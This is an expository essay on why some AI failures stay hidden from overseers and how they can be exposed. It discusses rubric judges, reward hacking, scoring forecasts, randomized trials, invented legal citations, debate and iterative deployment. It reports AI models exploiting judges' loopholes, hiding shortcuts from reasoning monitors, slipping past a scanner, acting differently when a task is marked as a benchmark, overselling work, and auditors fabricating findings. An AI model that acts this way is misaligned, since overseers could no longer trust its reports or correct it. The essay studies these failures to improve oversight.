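A better judge applies a rubric more accurately, but it cannot penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel's judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when they did not.

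When scored without the rubric on a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality fell by about a point. The answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to avoiding faults or getting the facts right. A rubric writer can fairly easily list what a good answer about chest pain should mention, but nobody could list every way it might mislead a patient. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell by 2 points.

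Using the strong judge more than halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science, but did not eliminate it in either. The researchers did not retrain the model with better-balanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also measured quality with a panel of AI models, which may be biased, for instance about length. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but its overall preferences, formed without a rubric, are harder to check.

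Writing a rubric therefore moves some of the oversight to before training starts, because someone has to anticipate the faults by then. Training does not penalize a fault that nobody anticipated.

### Which loophole does a model find first?

An AI judge can have many flaws that a model never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that which flaw a model exploits first depends on how often the model already produces the relevant kind of bad answer and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The product of these two rates is the rate at which the bad answer earns rewards.

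In the opening example, plain errors made up 30% of outputs and the overseer approved 10% of them, which gives 3 rewards per 100 outputs. Subtle errors made up 10% of outputs, but the overseer approved 70% of them, which gives 7. A developer who looked only at how common each kind of error was would have mistakenly worried more about the plain errors.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, where they could check every answer. Some AI judges accept absurd responses as correct, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers trained a small model against seven judges in 36 main runs, and it learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product of the judge's rate of wrongly accepting it and the model's tendency to produce it. Predictions based on the acceptance rate alone would have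 been right in 6 of those runs, and predictions based on the model's tendency alone in 2.

They also compared two related judges. The one that was more accurate on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one was exploited in only one of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept the absurd responses more often. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to whether a model trained against it will exploit it.

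Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the model had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and the reward for each attempt counted relative to the others. A trick gains little on an easy problem, where most attempts succeed, but on a hard one it may be the only attempt that earns anything. Subtle errors spread for the same reason in the harder version of the opening example, where the overseer approved little else.

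When the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, the model usually switched to another, and in three of four such runs they had correctly predicted which one. Repairing a judge one flaw at a time may therefore just lead the model to the next flaw.

A major limitation of these results is that the researchers had to plant the absurd responses in the model's earlier training, because it almost never produced them by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers). Without this step, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The experiment shows which flaw prevails once a model has the habit, but it provides little evidence about how often models pick up such habits in ordinary training.

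### Not every faulty checker does damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared faulty checkers with a perfect one. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer could work out exactly which features had caused each decision and score the explanation.

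One faulty checker rewarded an explanation if the features it cited were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowered this score, so the model learned to cite as many as it could. In one explanation, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94 out of 1, but the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When the researchers trained the same model with the perfect checker, its true score rose to an average of 0.87.

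Another checker tested only whether the model named the right decision. The model could do this almost from the start, so nearly every answer got full marks and 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing. Its explanations changed little in quality. Other imperfect checkers, including an AI judge, did no harm in this setting because they still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones.

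The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with other models and settings. The size of the damage varied a lot, but its direction was always the same. The models were small, and the task was far narrower than most advice. Still, the results suggest that not every flaw in an overseer will ruin a model. The harmful checkers gave too much credit for something the model could easily do more of, such as citing another feature.

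Changing what the overseer is asked to judge can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors, which question another model to find out whether it has hidden bad behaviour. Auditors that were scored on each investigation separately learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Training was more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. The researchers also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour, so that training would penalise false alarms. They could do this because they had planted the bad behaviour themselves and knew which models had none.

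### Training that taught silence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. For instance, a model may write that it will add a special case to get past a test. The overseer may not find such evidence in the finished program.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on this written reasoning. It uses an existing small training run that was not part of any released model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

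If the 26% increase applies to all shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number taken silently rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run.

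The mechanism resembles the one in the opening example. If the pressure reduced the reward for openly discussed shortcuts, silent ones became relatively more rewarding. But the loss here is worse in one respect, because training removed part of the evidence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed more errors, but they still had the same evidence as before.

If silent shortcuts earn more reward than openly discussed ones, training will make them more common, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Some researchers also want to know whether training can make models care about pleasing the grader for its own sake. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) describes a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety. The testers use invented documents to teach a model that its grader likes one thing and that another authority, such as its users or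 the law, likes something else. They then see whose wishes the model follows at different stages of its training. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect that OpenAI and Apollo Research had reported.

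## How can quiet failures be brought to light?

People can create some of the signals that quiet failures lack. They can write down predictions and later compare them with what happened, run an experiment, look up the facts in an answer, or test the overseer on cases that experts have already settled.

### Scoring predictions after the event

If a strategy memo predicts that a rival will cut its prices, anyone can check later whether it did. If the memo also gives a probability, they can score the prediction. The Brier score measures how far the probability was from what happened:

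Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the memo gives a 70% chance and the rival cuts its prices, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the rival doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. If the real chance of a price cut is 70%, for example, a forecast of 70% gets the best average score.

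| Stated probability | Score if the rival cuts prices | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting their true confidence. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, then on events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who answered 70% would average 0.42, while one who claimed to be certain they would happen would average 0.30. Since lower scores are better, a model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

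One good score may be luck, so forecasting tournaments use many questions. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI forecasting bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. On its scale, where zero means the teams did equally well, the bot team scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

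*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer round was closer still, at −0.26. A difference that small could easily be chance, although the four best individual forecasters were all human. The gap also narrowed on *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters were ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models were probably level.

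Scores also help identify whose judgment deserves attention. Metaculus picks its bot team by performance on a separate set of questions. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer round instead of the top ten, the score dropped from −0.26 to −12.08. An overseer who collects opinions on unscored advice has no comparable way to decide which advisers to leave out.

Small differences in skill are hard to detect even with this much scoring. In the spring round, the 95% confidence interval around the bots' −1.25 ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If the results kept the same spread, Metaculus would need more than 800 questions, not 99, to distinguish a gap of that size from chance, and a company that makes one major decision a year will never have that many results to score.

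Tournament questions also have to resolve within months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this point about the Metaculus results and adds that the company has not found AI models equal to superforecasters in its own client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and admits that its sample is small, but neither fact weakens its point about short questions. Skill at predicting next quarter's car deliveries may not carry over to predicting the shape of a market in 2032.

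Nor can anyone score a prediction about the path not taken, such as how sales would have grown without a new pricing scheme.

### Letting chance decide who gets the advice

The nurse who moved to another city on an AI system's advice could not see how her year would have gone at home. A randomized trial can make that comparison for a group, though not for her. Among nurses considering a move, researchers randomly choose who gets the advice. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, ambition and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. If their satisfaction differs a year later by more than chance would explain, the advice is the likely cause.

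In the earlier example, 70% of the nurses who moved were satisfied, but 80% would have been satisfied if they had stayed. Suppose a trial follows 100 nurses who get the advice and move, and 100 who don't get it and stay. Even if the advice made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least ten points about one time in ten, so the result would be suggestive at best. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the researchers would need nearly 300 nurses in each group.

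*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60% even when the advice concerned something serious and hard to reverse.

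The researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. On a five-point scale, those who had followed it answered about a point higher than those who had not. People in the control group who had followed the chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies reported the same one-point benefit. A developer who surveyed only the people given personal advice would miss this and conclude that the advice worked. On a combined measure of well-being, people who had the personal conversations were slightly worse off that day than those who had the hobby conversations, and two to three weeks later there was no difference.

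The control group shows that "I followed it and felt better" was no evidence for the personal advice in particular, but the trial does not show that the advice was useless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so both may have gained something compared with talking to nobody, and general well-being is an imprecise measure of whether someone was right to change jobs. The researchers had also added a filter that removed potentially harmful messages.

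Confidence can be misleading too. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and others discussed the question with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. The peer groups became more cautious and more accurate. However, all the forecasts concerned one company, and the optimists might have been more accurate if its shares had soared.

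Users' impressions are sometimes right. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two AI agents designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment, in a trial offered to 5,960 users of a Google health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and more of the agents' users felt prepared and satisfied. But users answered the survey right after the conversation, before they could know how the appointment would go.

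### When good answers lead to bad decisions

Some trials have exposed failures that an overseer could not have found by reading the model's answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios, including one in which a student develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Three doctors agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, and four others listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. When three AI models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

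The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People in the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and users were poor at telling which to believe. Replacing the participants with AI models acting as patients did not reveal these problems, because the simulated patients did much better and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

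Users with some training may fare better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with access to an AI model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it.

A trial of business advice in Kenya found that the same help can benefit some people and hurt others. In 2023, researchers gave half of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a training guide. The average effect on profits and revenues was close to zero, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. But results improved by about 15% among owners whose businesses were already doing well and fell by nearly 10% among the rest. The trial's research paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial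 Performance*, reports the gain more cautiously than the loss.

The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which reduced their margins. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business, such as a car wash selling cold drinks to waiting customers. An overseer who compared the two sets of advice would have found little wrong with either. The researchers could see the harm only because they tracked the businesses' accounts, had a control group, and looked at weak and strong businesses separately.

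Trials are slow compared with the pace of AI development. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and published in 2026, and by then much stronger models had replaced the ones they tested. Many decisions also happen only once, such as whether a particular company should merge, so a trial can't randomize them across hundreds of identical cases. And a trial needs an outcome that everyone accepts as a measure of success. Profit may be that measure for a car wash, but a eulogy has none.

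### Looking up the parts that can be checked

Some claims in a legal brief are much easier to check than others. For example, anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a cited court decision exists. AI models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and dates.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT submitted ten items of invented case law, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. This public database of court decisions about such incidents is maintained by hand. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill, which quoted the database's own figures.

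Invented citations meet every condition for a loud failure. Court records are independent of the lawyer who approved the brief. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check the citations and usually do so within weeks. Each citation is on a numbered page of a signed document, and nobody disputes that citing a nonexistent case is an error. The count of 2,184 includes only incidents that courts noticed and wrote about, so it doesn't measure how many briefs contain invented cases. Its growth reflects both more use of AI and more checking.

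Some legal research tools search real documents before they answer, but they still make errors of this kind. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A citation to a real case can still be misleading. Charlotin lists misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones, and a Pennsylvania entry from May 2026 has one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones. Someone has to read a real decision to discover that it does not support the brief's claim, and two lawyers may interpret the decision differently.

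A poor argument is even harder to expose. Suppose a lawyer argues in a brief that a tenant may stop paying rent because the heating has failed. The lawyer cites ten real cases and describes each accurately, but relies on a weak argument and neglects a strong one. The tenant loses, but the judge may have been unsympathetic, or the facts may have been against the tenant whatever the lawyer wrote. The defeat is therefore little evidence that the brief was poor, and no database collects briefs with this kind of flaw.

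If AI systems stop inventing cases, courts will see fewer scandals, but the quality of legal argument could stay the same or get worse. Separating out the parts that can be checked works best when the overseer uses the results to judge only those parts.

### Sound parts, unsound conclusion

An overseer who could check every part would still have to judge what the parts show together. In AI safety research, for example, someone must combine many findings into one estimate of whether a new model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if no single finding is.

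Separate findings may depend on one another. Suppose five studies each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five are misleading is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, the probability is still 20%. A reviewer who checks each study's data and code can't tell from them which case applies.

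When copies of one AI model do much of the work, more evidence can raise confidence without adding much information. Bowkis and colleagues therefore doubt that either splitting a hard judgment into easier ones or debate between AI systems will be enough.

Some of the easier pieces also require judgment. Even in a seemingly well-defined task, such as running a test for misbehaviour, someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

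### Testing the overseer with planted flaws

Researchers can give the overseer cases whose answers they already know, rather than waiting to learn whether an approval was wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged chatbot answers to medical questions, some accurate and some not. For one inaccurate answer about chest pain, 27% agreed that it was accurate and another 31% were neutral, so fewer than half rejected it. For an inaccurate answer about a rash, 22% thought it accurate. The 27% and 22% are false positive rates for members of the public, which nobody could calculate from ordinary use.

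The same approach can test whether an aid helps. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, recommends taking a model's answer to a real question and making a second version with a subtle flaw. Each evaluator sees one version, chosen at random. Some evaluators work alone while others get AI help, and the researchers compare how often each group finds the flaw. The question can be as open-ended as they like, because they don't need to know the perfect answer, only that one version is worse.

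Leike and colleagues had tested AI-written critiques on summaries of texts. The critiques helped people find more flaws, whether the summaries were written by AI models, written by people or deliberately damaged by people. Leike described the effect as fairly subtle, and the models they used are now very old. Critiques can help because it is easier to check a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find it unaided.

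A developer can also use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones get through. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 pieces of advice in which the developer has secretly planted 100 flaws. The overseer catches 30 of these, and also catches 15 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones, then those 15 are about 30% of the real flaws, so there were about 50 in all, and about 35 got past the overseer without leaving any other trace.

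The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the overseer catches only 15% of real flaws, then the 15 it found came from a total of 100, and it missed 85. Members of Leike's audience raised the related objection that evaluators might learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Leike agreed that this could be hard to avoid, and added that the flaws people had planted in the summaries were not especially difficult to find. Planted flaws may be especially unrepresentative of the errors that survive training against the same overseer.

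### Having two AI systems argue

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan, AI models debated questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

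This success came partly from the debaters' ability to quote the story. The software marked which quotations were genuine, so a debater could not pass off an invented passage as real. Two systems debating whether a nurse should move would have no equivalent text to quote.

Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested AI judges on a wider range of questions. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics problems, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Both studies used models far weaker than today's and needed questions with known answers. It is hard to check whether a method that works on those questions also works on open-ended advice, because there are no known answers to compare the advice against.

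Persuasive write-ups can mislead AI critics, as they sometimes misled Greenblatt's AI reviewers. A critic that reads only the write-up can't find what the write-up omits, so it needs the underlying data, code or documents. For much advice, these don't exist. A developer who relies on an AI critic also has to know when to trust it. Leike suggested using further AI systems to check the critic, but called knowing when to trust such an assistant a core open problem.

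### What remains for questions of value

The woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes could learn from a good trial how much such moves reduce falls and how often they leave people miserable. The family would still have to decide how much unhappiness the added safety is worth, and how much her father's refusal should count.

Asking more people does not show whether an answer is right. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a study in which people rated AI models' answers to moral problems as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. These ratings show which answers people preferred, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people also preferred the flattering answers. A debate about the father's move would only add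 the judge's opinion.

A developer can expose some failures on questions of value without settling the question. For example, the developer can give the system the same facts twice, once as a daughter who wants her father to move into a care home and once as the father who refuses. If both answers favor the person asking, at least one is wrong. This test would miss a system that gives everybody the same bad answer.

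People can also agree on a rule in advance. In the earlier example, a hospital's AI-drafted plan moved working-age patients ahead of retired ones. If the hospital's board decides that lost wages must not affect a patient's place in the queue, anyone who reads a plan that counts them can point to the line that breaks the rule. People can still disagree as much as before about whether the board chose the right rule.

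## Can developers learn from deployment if some failures stay quiet?

Scoring predictions, running trials and planting flaws all take extra work. Developers often rely on a simpler method, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. They release a model, watch for faults, correct them and apply the lessons to the next model.

### The case for releasing in steps

In a 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers could then prepare only by treating each existing system with far more caution than it seemed to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, so it thinks the way to make the next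 one safe is to learn from the current one. A longer extract in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI.

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI had already called its work iterative and empirical. Researchers would try to make capable systems follow human intentions and values, and find out which methods worked.

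Nobody can anticipate every fault before a model is in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes an example. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even though each step looks acceptable. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

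The faults in that example were fairly easy to recognize. OpenAI reports that in one incident the model wrote openly, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around an automated scanner. The company would have learned less if the model had not disclosed this.

Outsiders can also learn only from what a developer discloses. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the public learned only in August, after OpenAI's first announcements, how serious that summer's incidents with the company's agents had been.

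Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 post biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Quiet failures seldom produce such evidence, so they would almost never delay a release under that rule.

### Repairing only what comes to light

Suppose each new model inherits every unrepaired fault from the previous one and adds 100 faults that cause loud failures and 20 that cause quiet ones. Before the next release, developers find and repair 90% of the loud faults and 5% of the quiet ones.

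| After release | Loud faults left | Quiet faults left | Quiet faults left if repairs carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| 5 | 11 | 86 | 39 |
| 10 | 11 | 152 | 45 |

After the tenth release, the developers find 108 faults, of which 100 are loud. Quiet faults make up 93% of those that remain, but the developers could reasonably conclude from the faults they found that most of their model's faults are loud and that they repair nearly all of them.

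The last column assumes that fixing a loud fault sometimes removes quiet faults with the same cause. For example, training a model to stop claiming that untested code works might also stop it from claiming to have read sources that it hasn't. If 30% of the quiet faults disappear at each release for any reason, their number levels off at about 47. If 5% disappear, it keeps rising towards 380.

Faults do not pass from one real model to the next this neatly, because developers change much of the training each time. But developers tend to keep using the same kinds of data, graders and reviewers, and a blind spot in any of these can affect several successive models. The number of quiet faults that build up depends heavily on how far repairs carry over to later models, which is one of the main points in dispute.

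### When the next system's safety is the open-ended question

Bowkis and colleagues apply this worry to alignment research itself. Developers hope to hand more and more of that research to AI agents. Each generation of agents would help people study the next one and estimate how likely it is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability was low enough, developers would release the new agents, which would then help assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if the agents doing the research are not scheming or sabotaging it.

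Their argument starts from the fact that researchers can't put a very capable system in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes instead, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system, and people's judgment on such a fuzzy task may be systematically wrong.

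Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research that makes models more capable, in which a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. The benchmark may be imperfect, but it comes much closer to measuring what the team wants.

Some wrong judgments will survive review. Agents trained on human approval tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name containing "scheming test", which could reveal the test to the model. Agents can also produce research faster than anyone can read it, and in time they may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

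Errors can then build on one another. People now usually devise the measures of alignment, and agents try to improve a model's score on them. If agents devise the measures too, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that relies on it. Findings that share an assumption can also fail together, for instance if the next generation of agents gains an ability that earlier studies assumed it would lack.

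In most fields, later experiments or practical use would expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because an assessment that is too favourable leads developers to release the system. The first clear sign of the error could then be the catastrophe the assessment was supposed to prevent. They conclude that agents must learn to make these judgments well the first time.

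The argument applies only to a system capable enough that withdrawing it would come too late. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached all users, but the company withdrew it within days. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. They also don't estimate how often undetected errors would be serious enough to reverse a safety assessment.

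### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a researcher on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a related problem. The most informative way to check some work is to use it and see what happens, but this can be dangerous. Giving a new drug to a patient directly tests whether it works, but if the drug fails, the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a person would.

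The researcher's other example is an AI system that learns to make money. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company, by any legal means. Each test is more direct and riskier, both financially and legally, than the one before. But the risk rises fairly smoothly, and even at the last stage a reckless developer could try several times and learn from the results.

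Alignment research may have no such series of steps, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than people), observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. Rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers is safer, but it can also reward persuasive mistakes.

The researcher describes only the feedback in the money-making example as fairly safe. A system that learns from it could still turn out to be misaligned. The concern is that if work on capabilities gets useful feedback and work on alignment doesn't, AI agents may advance capabilities much faster than alignment, even if the alignment problem has a solution.

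Medicine has steps between the lab dish and the general public, such as trials with a few volunteers. OpenAI's limited internal use of its model for long tasks was a similar step, and it exposed faults. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a drug, may act differently when it is being tested. In peralice's experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark.

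### What results and customers can correct

Much open-ended work eventually produces a measurable result, as the researcher at the AI Security Institute concedes. The researcher gives the example of a document on company culture, which is hard to grade, but a developer could measure its effect on profits. Similarly, an idea for improving AI models may be hard to judge, but it eventually leads to better benchmark scores or doesn't.

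A developer also sees many more results than any one customer, so it can detect differences that no single customer could notice. In the earlier example, a company needed about 40 decisions to tell a good strategist from a poor one. Suppose a developer randomly gives one version of a model to 10,000 small businesses and another version to 10,000 more. After a year, 50% of the first version's plans have succeeded and 52% of the second's. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 trials.

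This is a serious reply to the claim that open-ended failures must stay quiet, but it requires the developer to follow up and the owners to agree on what counts as success. The results also take a year. By then the developer will probably have replaced both versions, although it could still use the results to train the next one. The method can't help where a single failure would be irreversible.

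Developers also have a commercial reason to fix faults. A customer who keeps finding false reports of completed work in a model's output may switch to a competitor. The same faults hinder developers when they use AI for their own research.

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt therefore expected the faults he had seen to become rarer. He saw about a 70% chance that within a year they would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

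Greenblatt also thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree, a program can't verify the answer, and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work. Both forecasts can come true. Users might find in April 2027 that models rarely oversell a finished program, but this would be poor evidence that developers had also solved the problem for advice on questions that divide experts.

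How much commercial repairs help with such work depends, in Greenblatt's view, on how developers make them:

| How developers fix the faults | Likely effect on hard-to-check safety work |
|---|---|
| Collect better training data for research tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Perhaps little improvement |
| Concentrate on goals that are easy to measure and have AI optimize them | None |
| Develop better oversight for tasks on which people mostly agree | Helps with some of it, but not nearly enough to hand the work over to AI |
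| Find general methods that carry good behaviour from one kind of task to another | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless the models are scheming |

Commercial pressure could also make some faults harder to see. Greenblatt expects companies to start training models on real customers' work, partly to remove faults that make the models less useful. He warns that this could teach a model to avoid ever being caught cheating. Under such training, a model that hides its cheating more effectively could earn more reward than one that stops cheating.

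He got partial results by having another AI model review the work, which requires no retraining. By his rough estimate, reviewers and prompts he tailored to specific faults solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. He had to use his own judgment to set them up, and thinks a general-purpose version would have worked less well.

### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

If good judgment carries over from one kind of work to another, developers may not need feedback on every kind of task. They could train models on mathematics, programming and a growing range of other tasks that are mostly easy to verify, and expect the models to improve at strategy and ethics too. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for this suggestion.

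Models already perform well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing reliably. Models probably learned to write well from human feedback on similar tasks, so their success does not show that skill in programming carried over to writing. The same feedback would not work for tasks that people judge badly.

This alternative explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out carry-over. To separate the two, researchers would have to train a model only on checkable tasks and then test it on open-ended ones whose answers they knew. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such answers. One is research projects that finished after the model's training data ended. Researchers could give the model a project's early notes, have it try to continue the work, and compare its judgments with the project's eventual findings. The other is questions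 that specialists can judge but other people can't.

They also discuss a narrower version of the idea, in which the training task closely resembles the one that matters. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, but they can grade predictions of the results of existing honesty tests, so they train the agent to make those predictions. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will become good at predicting the results of poor tests. To find out whether the training had worked, the developers would still need to be able to judge the experiments the agent designs.

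### Where the sides part

One disagreement is about how much the behaviour of today's models reveals about future ones. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he expects developers to cope if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect. When a person can see the problem by reading a record of what the model did, developers have ground truth and can keep adjusting the model until the problem is gone.

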